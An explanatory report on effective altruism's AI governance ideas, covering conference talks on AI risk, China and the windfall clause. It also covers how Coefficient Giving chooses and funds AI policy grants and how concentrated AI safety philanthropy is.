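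Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays interested in a subject while its reasons for that interest change. He had noticed this in himself, having first worried about accidents and later about instability. Such a change can be an honest response to evidence, but it can also mean that people chose the conclusion first. He argued that the movement was badly placed to tell which had happened, because AI was fun to talk about and had become part of the movement's culture, sceptical experts seldom read the arguments closely enough to rebut them, and non-experts were afraid of sounding foolish.

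When a doctoral student in machine learning said he was sceptical and asked how to help, Garfinkel suggested writing a blog post. A reply to the talk, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, said bluntly, "We have no good critics." Two years later, 80,000 Hours published a long interview in which Garfinkel again criticised the classic arguments about AI risk but still supported expanding AI safety work. The interview's introduction said those arguments had motivated millions of dollars of spending and many career changes.

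### Ding on China and the arms race

Ding thought that people who discussed rivalry with China, the concrete form of the race Dafoe feared, had been too vague to be useful, and he included himself. He spoke at the London conference in 2019, a year and a half after publishing *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. That report had combined measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity into a single index that put China's AI capability at about half that of the United States. In the talk, which appears in 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, he said this was not a good approximation.

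Ding argued that "AI" and "China" were both too broad as units of analysis. The AI industry has layers, from basic software tools, about two-thirds of them American, to consumer products, and a country can be strong in one layer and weak in another. Chinese companies also do not always act together. Ding described a dispute over a technical standard for 5G networks in which Lenovo, a Chinese company, sided with the American firm Qualcomm against Huawei, which is also Chinese. Lenovo had to apologize publicly when the news leaked.

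These abstractions made it easy to talk of an arms race. During the Cold War each side could count missiles, but Ding asked what exactly the United States and China were racing to obtain. He criticised a Washington think tank's proposal to suspend all scientific cooperation with China because it would hurt American companies and remove a way to build trust. Meetings between American and Soviet scientists had helped reduce tension during the Cold War.

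Ding drew on history to argue that American strength before 1914 came more from machine tools, which let factories make sewing machines, bicycles and guns from interchangeable parts, than from new industries such as electricity and chemicals. The usual explanation for Britain's relative decline in the late nineteenth century is that Germany and the United States led in those new industries, but Ding thought they spread too slowly to have much effect on productivity before 1914. By analogy, the country that benefits most from AI may be the one that spreads it through ordinary industry, regardless of which country has the best laboratory. He told researchers to look at dull subjects such as the software that connects factory machines. He advised those who wanted to specialise in China to learn Mandarin if they had the appetite, or else to read widely in English and rely on machine translation.

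Ding was still distinguishing invention from diffusion in the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy* (2025), an interview that also covered whether an arms race exists. Testing his theory will take years of productivity data. The London talk had little visible success in changing how people talk, even within the movement. One attendee at a 2023 conference praised American controls on chip exports to China as "so so good" and suggested luring away Chinese engineers as well.

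### The windfall clause

O'Keefe (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, focused on the profits of advanced AI rather than its dangers. If AI made one company extraordinarily rich, existing inequality gives little reason to expect that the money would spread by itself, and AI might make inequality worse by replacing the cheap industrial labour through which poorer countries have developed. O'Keefe proposed that companies should promise now, before any of them is close to such wealth, to give away a large part of it.

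O'Keefe defined a windfall as annual profits above 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The amount a company owed would rise in steps, like income tax. Suppose the world economy is $100 trillion, which puts the threshold at $1 trillion, and a clause claims half of all profits above it. A company with profits of $900 billion would owe nothing, while one with profits of $1.4 trillion would owe $200 billion, half of the $400 billion above the threshold.

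The timing makes the idea plausible, because a company that will probably never reach the threshold gives up little by signing and gains some goodwill from employees, officials and the public. American directors must act in their shareholders' interests, but O'Keefe had found seven cases in which shareholders challenged a company's philanthropy, and the courts sided with the company each time. Those gifts were all far smaller, however, and a judge who would allow a donation to a university might not allow one of half a trillion dollars.

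The moderator's questions showed that enforcement was a harder problem, because a company rich enough to owe a windfall might be powerful enough to ignore the contract. O'Keefe suggested basing the agreement in a country with strong courts, but did not expect the project to solve this. The clause also did not cover who should control the AI. When the moderator asked why governments shouldn't simply tax the profits, he replied that governments spend mostly on their own voters, whereas the benefits of AI ought to reach everyone. He still wanted governments to have some influence, partly so that they would not be tempted to nationalise the companies.

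The work had begun in the summer of 2018, according to O'Keefe's later post *Introducing AI Benefits*. The full report, *The Windfall Clause*, followed the talk. It reviews the motives for the policy and compares it with alternatives. O'Keefe and Cihon wrote it with colleagues including Dafoe, Leung and Garfinkel.

O'Keefe had pitched the idea informally to a few organisations and reported generally positive reactions. The nearest existing arrangement was at OpenAI, which had just capped its investors' returns and promised everything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled it. OpenAI abandoned that cap when it restructured in 2025. O'Keefe's version was legally binding, which was supposed to prevent roughly this sort of failure if a company wanted to drop its promise once its profits began to look large. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a later proposal that grew out of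 the clause, describes a body that would hold any windfall on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people, but it would have no money until companies agreed to pay.

### Evaluations, compute and less time

By early 2023, attendees at CEA's conference in the San Francisco Bay Area were discussing specific ways to control AI. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023), Beth Barnes presented work by a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The team was developing tests for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models, and standards that would make a company's right to scale up or release a model depend on the results. If a test can show when a model becomes dangerous, a company can promise in advance what it will do at that point, even if it thinks the danger is unlikely.

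*Some things I heard about AI governance at EAG* (2023) is a pseudonymous attendee's account of what people said at the conference. It reports that Barnes's team was optimistic that the companies would cooperate, even with costly tests, but thought it important to move fast, while the companies still regarded the abilities in question as speculative and would agree to restrict them. It also describes a popular compromise between self-regulation and law, in which companies agree on a set of tests and the government then makes them compulsory for newcomers. This resembles Leung's DNA example, but gives the state a stronger role at the end. The drawback of the compromise is that established firms write the rules for their future competitors.

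Barnes's idea had more visible effects than any earlier proposal. Her team became METR, an independent organisation whose mission she described in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) as making sure that dangerous AI does not take the world by surprise. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk from 2025, covers the resulting company policies, in which evaluation results can trigger tighter information security. The host of 80,000 Hours' podcast called METR's research on autonomous abilities "super influential" and widely read in policy circles. This praise comes from within the movement, but the existence of the company policies supports it. Their existence does not show that companies will follow them when a failed test would delay an important product.

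The other new subject was compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. The attendee heard proposals ranging from a duty to report how much compute a company uses to a fixed ceiling on it. Lennart Heim, a GovAI researcher, explained the appeal of regulating compute in 80,000 Hours' *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*. He said that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time, which is few enough for a regulator to watch. Talks on compute were not confined to EA Global. Heim gave one at a meetup of Berlin's effective altruists in June 2023, which *Introduction to compute governance* advertised. The EU's AI Act later used compute in a similar way, with a model presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

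Time had also become a concern in career planning. In 2017 Dafoe expected machine intelligence to bring great changes sometime between the early 2020s and 2080. The 2023 attendee asked whether people still had time to reach the government posts that would matter in a crisis, and found the plan of placing "friends in high places" badly underspecified. A first draft of the post imagined these friends swiftly smashing and unplugging machines, but the author removed "smash" after a reader warned that outsiders might think the post was proposing terrorism.

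### Where the ideas and the dissent came from

Most of these talks publicised work already under way. O'Keefe's project was a year old when he presented it, and Barnes described projects her team was already running. According to the notice for Ding in *Re-deciphering China's AI dream*, he drew mainly on more than 70 issues of his newsletter of translated Chinese writing. Leung was studying how companies and the US government had fought over earlier technologies. *What does history tell us about the future of AI?* (Clifford, 2021) later discussed Leung's doctoral thesis on who will govern AI. Dafoe's talk came closest to announcing a new field, but even he said that much of the thinking existed and was not public yet. The clearest exception was Garfinkel, who said he gave his talk largely because there was so little sceptical writing he could recommend.

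A talk could put an unfinished idea in front of several hundred people who might fund it, join the work or find its flaws, which a paper could not do. In answer to questions, Leung admitted that she had no remedy for an errant company, and O'Keefe admitted that a rich enough company might escape the law.

Nearly all the dissent came from people who already thought AI deserved attention. The harshest criticism of AI policy work came from Yudkowsky, who was more worried about AI than the speakers were. He had written on the messaging channel of the 2022 Washington conference that everyone in the field was there because they did not understand "which technical problems are hard, or which political problems are impossible, or both". The attendee who quoted this had previously seen only fragments of policy proposals, and left the 2023 conference with a list of proposals and a more charitable view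 of the field.

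## How the largest funder chooses AI governance grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder that people planning an AI policy institute can approach. It publishes its criteria and much of its procedure, but at nearly every step the outcome depends on the judgement of a few staff.

### Funding a field without knowing which policies help

In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme, explained his team's reasoning. He began with the break-up of the Soviet Union, which left more than 27,000 nuclear weapons in danger of falling into the wrong hands. Two American foundations paid for a task force on the problem, and one foundation's president arranged for its authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then introduced a law that had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads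 by 2013. One author recalled that the senators had already been working on a similar scheme, so the foundations may deserve only part of the credit. Muehlhauser used the story to show how beneficial technology governance can be, and warned readers not to infer that AI urgently needs arms control.

Muehlhauser's team focused on transformative AI, but grantees did not have to be concerned about it. A seminar on present-day AI for congressional staff could qualify if the team thought it would improve the odds of a good outcome later.

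But Muehlhauser's team often could not tell which policies would improve those odds. Besides his doubts about regulation, he did not know whether faster AI development would be good or bad. It might bring economic growth that made politics more cooperative, or it might leave less time to prepare safeguards. He called this "sign uncertainty" because the effect of reaching a goal could be positive or negative.

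In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. A second grant of the same size has the same chance of success, but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is only 20 units, or $50,000 per unit, even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm. If the chance of harm rose to 40 per cent, the expected value would be zero. Hits-based giving can therefore work even if many grants achieve nothing, but it can tolerate far fewer that do harm.

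Muehlhauser met this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other fields, such as technical safety research. His team mostly responded by funding research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, and by supporting scholarships, career advice, new institutions, and training for officials and companies. It paid for advocacy only where staff were already convinced of a goal, such as better methods for checking that an advanced AI system is reliable. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of such goals in 2020 because his views were still changing too much.

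This approach postpones the uncertainty without removing it. The people an institute trains will eventually argue for particular policies, and some of those policies may do harm. Open Philanthropy was betting that these people would choose policies better than its own staff could in 2020. That was a reasonable bet in a young field, but it made choosing the right people more important than deciding which policies to support.

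Muehlhauser listed 37 grants made since 2015 that were at least partly meant to affect AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. He roughly estimated that in 22 of the grants, more than 90 per cent of the money supported governance work. Some grants supported a single scholar, such as Dafoe, who received one at Yale in 2017 and another at Oxford in 2018. Others went to established Washington think tanks that did not originate in effective altruism, including the Center for a New American Security and the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff. The list also includes grants to OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

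### From first conversation to payment

Open Philanthropy gave its programme officers, the staff responsible for each field, unusual freedom from the start. Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process in its early years, argued in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that the funder could make better-informed decisions by involving as few people as possible. An officer who knows a field well can back an idea before there is enough evidence to persuade a committee.

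In March 2017 the funder turned this into a "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40 per cent, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10 per cent had to pass only basic checks for risks to the funder. An officer who recommended $20 million in grants could direct up to $10 million of it to projects that senior staff did not fully support. The obvious drawback is that fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake.

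The current procedure, set out in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, usually has five stages:

1. An investigator finds a possible grantee, has an initial conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Some teams skip this stage.
2. If the colleagues are interested, the investigator studies the proposal in depth. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time.
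3. The investigator writes a fuller case, and senior staff decide whether to approve it, often within one or two weeks.
4. A separate legal entity carries out its own checks and pays the grant.
5. The investigator follows the work, commonly with a call or form every six months, and later considers a renewal.

Staff discretion matters most at the start, because staff identify most grantees themselves. Someone no investigator knows may never be considered, except through an open call. Certain senior staff also have a small pool of money for grants that bypass the standard approval process.

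*Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), adapted from internal guidance, lists questions for staff to consider during the investigation. Staff ask whom they are betting on, what need the work would fill, whether another funder is better placed to pay, and what a thoughtful friend who expected the grant to fail would say. Investigators sometimes add a rough estimate of cost-effectiveness. For longtermist grants, they estimate how much the work might reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. Nobody can measure that directly, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions the investigator chooses.

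Levine wrote that many of the funder's favourite grants went to an excellent person with no strings attached. If staff preferred a different plan from the applicant's, they were supposed to ask whether the applicant knew better. They also looked for requests that were too small. Asking applicants what they would do with twice as much money had often led to a much better grant, because applicants tended to request what they thought they could get.

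Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* acknowledges that if staff mention in these conversations that they like an activity, a grantee will occasionally come back with a major proposal for it, even when the grantee has good reasons to think it a bad idea. Staff therefore try to say when a remark is casual, but a grantee who depends on the next grant may still act on it.

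The fourth stage rarely changes anything. Coefficient Giving's staff formally only recommend grants, and the money comes from bodies such as donor-advised funds and the Good Ventures Foundation. More than 99.5 per cent of the grants that staff have conditionally approved have gone ahead, and in most of the other cases the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, both sit on the four-member board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and Tuna chairs it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

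Open Philanthropy publishes less of this reasoning than it once did. At first it tried to publish detailed reasons for every grant, but by 2017 it wrote at length mainly about larger or more controversial ones. Its investigators also predict how grants will turn out. By 2019 it had stopped publishing these predictions, although staff still used them when deciding on renewals.

### The open call for AI governance proposals

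Toner had presented Open Philanthropy's practice of not asking for applications as a strength, arguing that writing them wastes grantees' time. By 2024, however, it was running an open call for work on AI governance, which gave people outside its network a way to apply for funding. The call stayed open until 25 January 2026, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* listed six subject areas.

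| Subject area | Examples of eligible work |
|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Tests of AI models, oversight of computing power, security for model weights |
| Policy development | Government proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out |
| Frontier company policy | Incident reporting, outside audits, commitments triggered by test results |
| International AI governance | Ways for the most important states to cooperate |
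| Law | Liability, antitrust, drafting of AI legislation |
| Strategic analysis and threat modelling | Forecasts of AI progress, studies of how a catastrophe might happen |

The areas are broad, but the call excluded work unlikely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. A lawyer could apply for money to study who should pay if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, but even an excellent proposal to study discrimination by hiring software would probably have been rejected.

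Coefficient Giving said it expected many strong applicants to differ significantly from most of its staff, but that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its grants would probably improve an applicant's odds. These statements are compatible because an applicant could disagree with staff and still address catastrophic risk, for example by arguing that a popular policy was unwise or that the evidence for a particular danger was weak. Staff also looked for "strategic judgment", which included being sensitive to the scale of a problem and open about one's reasoning. Effective altruists value both highly, so a sceptic trained in the movement's way of arguing might do better than someone who shared its conclusions but argued like a trade unionist or a diplomat.

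The other criteria were a plausible account of how the work would reduce the risk, a record of managing similar projects, awareness of what could go wrong, and a reasonable budget. For research, staff preferred a leader with a good publication record who worked at or with an established institution. They usually wanted first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and suggested that people with smaller projects try other funders first.

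The funder set a higher standard for general support than for project grants, because it is harder to assess everything an organisation does. Applicants for general support needed a record of success and plans that closely resembled their past work. This is understandable, but it means newcomers seldom get the freedom that Levine described as a feature of the funder's best grants.

An applicant began with an expression of interest meant to take no more than an hour. If staff liked it, the applicant spent another two to six hours on a full proposal, and a successful proposal led to the usual investigation. Staff judged the expression of interest mainly on the plan and on the applicant's record and strategic judgement. They could also consult outside advisers whose names the applicant might not know.

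So many people applied that in October 2024 the funder said it would start rejecting some proposals it would previously have taken further. It closed the call fifteen months later, saying it wanted staff to spend more time looking for important gaps and filling them. It expected to open similar calls but had not decided when.

### Stated principles

Berger and Oehlsen set out the principles behind these choices in 2025. The first is to focus on the highest-stakes risks, such as catastrophic misuse of AI or a loss of human control over it. They think governments have a crucial role in reducing those risks, and they find some proposals valuable, including California's law on the largest AI developers. But proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms often strikes them as overly restrictive.

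Berger and Oehlsen don't give an example of a rule they consider excessive or estimate what such rules cost. Both would strengthen their argument, because people who suffer smaller harms may reasonably want protection even if it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The second principle is to support experts who disagree with the funder and with each other. Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers by groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. In the other, RAND, an American research organisation, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The studies looked at somewhat different conditions, but their findings supported opposite conclusions. Open Philanthropy also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly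 challenged its thinking about AI risk.

These examples do show tolerance. Muehlhauser also wrote in 2024 that the funder had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental premises, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks. But the papers Berger and Oehlsen chose are about how large those risks are, so they do not show that the funder would support someone who thinks the subject deserves less attention than present harms.

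The third principle, that work on catastrophic risk should remain bipartisan, has been harder to apply. Muehlhauser acknowledged in November 2024 that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, and that this made work with conservative audiences especially urgent. But Good Ventures had told his team that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so the team recommended those projects to other donors.

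Muehlhauser said the restriction made little practical difference, because millions of dollars were available and his team had found only a few projects that met its standard. Others in the movement replied that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting such projects. If so, a shortage of good proposals would not show that the restriction was harmless. Good Ventures later agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre work, case by case.

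### Faster decisions in 2026

In September 2026, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving described a much faster system in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A typical grant in these fields now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff have shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants they consider clearly good enough.

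In one case, staff approved a $10 million initial grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him. Under the standard timetable, the investigation alone would typically have taken at least a month. The institute belongs to the technical side of the programme, but the faster procedure also applies to governance grants.

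Grants have also become larger. As of September 2026, most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving had ever made for global catastrophic risks dated from that year. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new technical research organisation. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and whose work informs AI policy, is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what the funder had given it over the previous four. Muehlhauser was one of the two grantmakers who recommended the Epoch AI grant.

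The case for speed is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and an institute that receives money now has more time to hire people and become useful. The funder also expects other philanthropists to bring large sums into the field, and wants organisations ready to spend them well. These reasons are sound if the forecast is roughly right. But a quick investigation leaves less time to notice how a project might do harm, the kind of failure that worried Muehlhauser in 2020. A small first grant limits the damage because staff can decline to renew it, but that safeguard is weaker for a new organisation that begins with $160 million.

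Staff also rely less on incoming applications. In a recruitment notice from late 2025, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser distinguished "passive" grantmaking, in which staff assess the renewals and proposals that reach them, from "active" grantmaking, in which they decide what project the field lacks, look for a suitable founder and persuade that person to accept a grant. He wanted people to develop AI policy in neglected countries, build technology for verifying international AI treaties and create better systems for reporting incidents, but few promising applicants had proposed such work.

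In September 2026 the funder launched Project Tailwind, a public call for people to found AI safety organisations. The funder is also using talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals, according to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*. Founders can ask for $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, or $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation. A team with exceptional credentials can ask for $200 million or more. The strongest candidates may go straight to a short pitch meeting, after which staff aim to decide quickly, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

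Active grantmaking gives the funder more say over which institutions exist. In 2019 Levine urged colleagues to be wary of asking people to do something other than their first choice. Tailwind's founders can still propose their own ideas, and Muehlhauser says his team reshapes each active project around the founder's strengths and opinions. But when staff recruit a founder to fill a gap they have identified, the founder starts from the funder's view of what is missing.

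Caleb Watney is now responsible for many of these judgements in Washington. Coefficient Giving announced his appointment in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported early on, and had previously worked for a centrist Democratic think tank and free-market ones. He is taking over American AI policy from Muehlhauser, who will concentrate on international policy and on AI governance more generally. Watney's background fits the aim of bipartisanship, though his move from grantee to funder also shows how small the field is.

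His team will have a great deal of discretion. In a job notice from the summer of 2026, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving said it expected each new AI policy grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. It wanted some of them to help build bipartisan coalitions that could survive a change of government.

### What applicants can learn from a refusal

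In November 2024, Muehlhauser tried to correct several misunderstandings about his team's decisions. He wrote that his team declined the vast majority of opportunities, for many reasons, and that most guesses he had heard about why it refused particular projects were wrong. Staff often declined projects they thought were good and important, because another funder was a better fit or because they had other priorities that quarter. He added that a grant did not mean his team endorsed everything about the grantee.

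The open call gave applicants little help in telling these reasons apart. Coefficient Giving planned to reply to everyone, but in most cases without feedback on the first form. After October 2024, a rejected applicant could not know whether the proposal was weak or had arrived when staff were too busy. Project Tailwind offers even less help, because Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer every submission and automatically filters out those that seem unrelated to catastrophic risk or that its systems identify as written by AI. An applicant who hears nothing may have been passed over for a better idea or filtered out by mistake.

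Individual donors' preferences add to the confusion. Muehlhauser's team advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures, each with their own restrictions. Those donors turned down most of its recommendations, so an applicant could impress the staff and still receive no funding.

Even organisations that the staff admire can be short of money. Muehlhauser said in 2026 that such an organisation's extra plans might be useful but not quite cost-effective enough, or that it might be waiting for someone to have time to consider a renewal. His explanation is plausible, since the funder has repeatedly said it has too few grantmakers, but it is hard for outsiders to check because only the staff know why they refused a particular grant.

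Applicants turned down at the first stage learn little more than that Coefficient Giving will not fund their proposal now. Those who reach a full investigation can learn more from the investigator's questions, but long discussions with funders do not always produce a clear answer. After several conversations and emails with AI safety donors, the director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, was still confused about why they would not fund the group. The donors said other opportunities seemed more valuable, but the director did not know exactly how they had measured that.

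## How much money there is and how few sources it has

An AI policy institute that Coefficient Giving turns down has few other places to ask for a grant of the same size. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly seven-tenths of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, and most of the money it directs comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The funder doesn't list governance research separately in its published totals, so it is uncertain how much of the money goes there.

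### Coefficient Giving's spending on AI

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and as of September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It says this money covers technical safety, security and field-building. Field-building can include fellowships and courses for people who want to work on policy, but it is unclear from that description whether grants to policy institutes count.

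Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a platform for funding AI safety projects, gives a higher figure for 2025: $409 million. This includes $324 million from Coefficient Giving's fund for transformative AI and $85 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. The broader fund may include some work unrelated to AI, but the public lists behind the total are also incomplete. For example, the $160 million grant to Resolution was still missing from them in the autumn of 2026.

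Individual grants give some idea of the governance share. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,995,207 for GovAI in February 2025, a few months after an earlier grant, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record, *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. That is less than 1 per cent of the $351 million for the year. Governance probably receives a minority of the money, because policy researchers mostly need salaries, whereas technical researchers also need expensive computing power. Manifund also runs Trace, a database that sorts grants by cause, but warns that AI assigned most of the labels and that some funders' totals are guesses.

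Even the field's total funding is uncertain. In 2024 Coefficient Giving estimated that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic AI risk was probably below $200 million a year. But its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for the latter. Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be more than 84 per cent of the smaller total, but only 22 to 37 per cent of the larger one. The later estimate may use a wider definition, but the funder's calculated share for 2024 depends heavily on which total is used.

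### The other funders

The table shows Manifund's figures for the nine funders expected to give the most to AI safety in 2026, and for the effective altruism movement's own fund, which is much smaller. The figures include funding for technical work, and many are rough estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
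| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | A Swiss non-profit's own funds |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
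| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | $1.2 million | $4 million | Donors to EA Funds |

Across all 13 funders that Manifund lists, Coefficient Giving's share was about 72 per cent in 2025 and would fall to about 54 per cent in 2026. This apparently rapid diversification depends mainly on uncertain forecasts for two funders. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026, and Longview's $200 million target comes from a recruitment page that it has since removed. Without those two funders, Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be about 71 per cent.

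Some funders with separate names also share money. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019 and was its only funder until 2026. His priorities include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI, so he is a possible donor for groups that want strict controls. But in the fund's main 2026 round, Moskovitz was to pay $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended, or 46 per cent. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which part-time evaluators recommend grants.

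Longview mostly advises large donors on where to give. It had directed $266 million to reducing AI risk since 2018, according to the July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The *Bulletin* also noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

EA Funds, which pools donations from people in the movement, is much smaller. Its Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of CEA and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Each grant was usually $10,000 to $150,000, enough to pay one person or start a small project. In 2024 Coefficient Giving listed it as one of several funders to try for projects below $200,000 a year. The fund's giving then fell from $5 million or $6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its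 outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy.

EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which supports AI governance as well as technical safety and started with about $1 million. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has become a larger source of small grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million in total. BlueDot received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has since taken over one of Coefficient's grant programmes. Someone who applies to both BlueDot and Coefficient may therefore be applying twice for money from the same fortune.

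Coefficient Giving is trying to reduce its reliance on Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. The couple therefore still supplied roughly four-fifths. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple was approaching a "spend-down rate", meaning a pace that would eventually use up their fortune, so organisations that depend on them will at some point need other donors.

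Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, supply a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to recognise that progress in AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some. A mistake by a donor this large can leave a whole line of work short of money. Coefficient Giving also says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures would make. This claim is partly a sales pitch. The admission about technical research is more persuasive because it doesn't flatter the funder.

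### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, Open Philanthropy had a possible rival of similar size. The Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in late February to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, MacAskill and three colleagues (2022) described it as testing new funding models.

Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year. By the end of June it had awarded 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to a news report copied by Longterm Wiki, and by September the total was $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's senior staff resigned. They wrote in an open letter, quoted by Fortune (2022), that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable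 to honor".

The amount AI policy groups lost is difficult to work out. The Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, but that included technical research. FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, and the rest averages less than half a million dollars per recipient. It was also unclear how much of the awarded money the fund had paid out. Even groups that had received their grants worried that the bankruptcy proceedings would force them to return the money.

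ProPublica, a news organisation with other income, had a grant from Building a Stronger Future, another of Bankman-Fried's charities, with payments due in 2023 and 2024. When it learned that the payments were on hold, its leaders told staff that they would use other resources to continue the work, an option that a new policy institute with one donor would not have had.

No donor of similar ambition soon replaced the Future Fund. In 2024, Coefficient Giving said that each of the other philanthropists it advised on AI gave far less than it did, but that together they were likely to give more than $50 million that year.

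The Future Fund was less than nine months old when it failed, so many of its grantees predated it and could return to earlier funders. Its collapse was therefore a mild test of how much grantees depend on one source. Open Philanthropy has supported some institutes for most of their existence, and they would find its withdrawal harder to survive. Moskovitz and Tuna's money doesn't depend on a cryptocurrency exchange, but grantees could still lose funding if the couple's wealth or priorities changed.

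### Whether the movement spends more on AI or on global health

In November 2026, critics and defenders of effective altruism seemed to contradict each other about where its money goes. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counted about $840 million in Coefficient Giving grants for 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Two weeks earlier, in the report carried by eNCA, Robinson had said that for years global health had received much more than AI.

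One reason for the difference is that Jacobin, a socialist magazine, counted a single donor. Much of the movement's money for global health goes through GiveWell. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025. Some of that came from Coefficient Giving and may already be included in Jacobin's $150 million, so the combined total is between $418 million and $568 million.

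Jacobin's $490 million category also covers more than AI. Coefficient Giving committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, and its own figure for AI was $351 million. AI's share also depends on which total is used. Jacobin took its total from a public database, and long-term risk makes up 58 per cent of it. Berger's total for all causes was over $1 billion, of which $351 million is at most 35 per cent. If the $351 million leaves out some policy grants, the true share for AI is somewhat higher.

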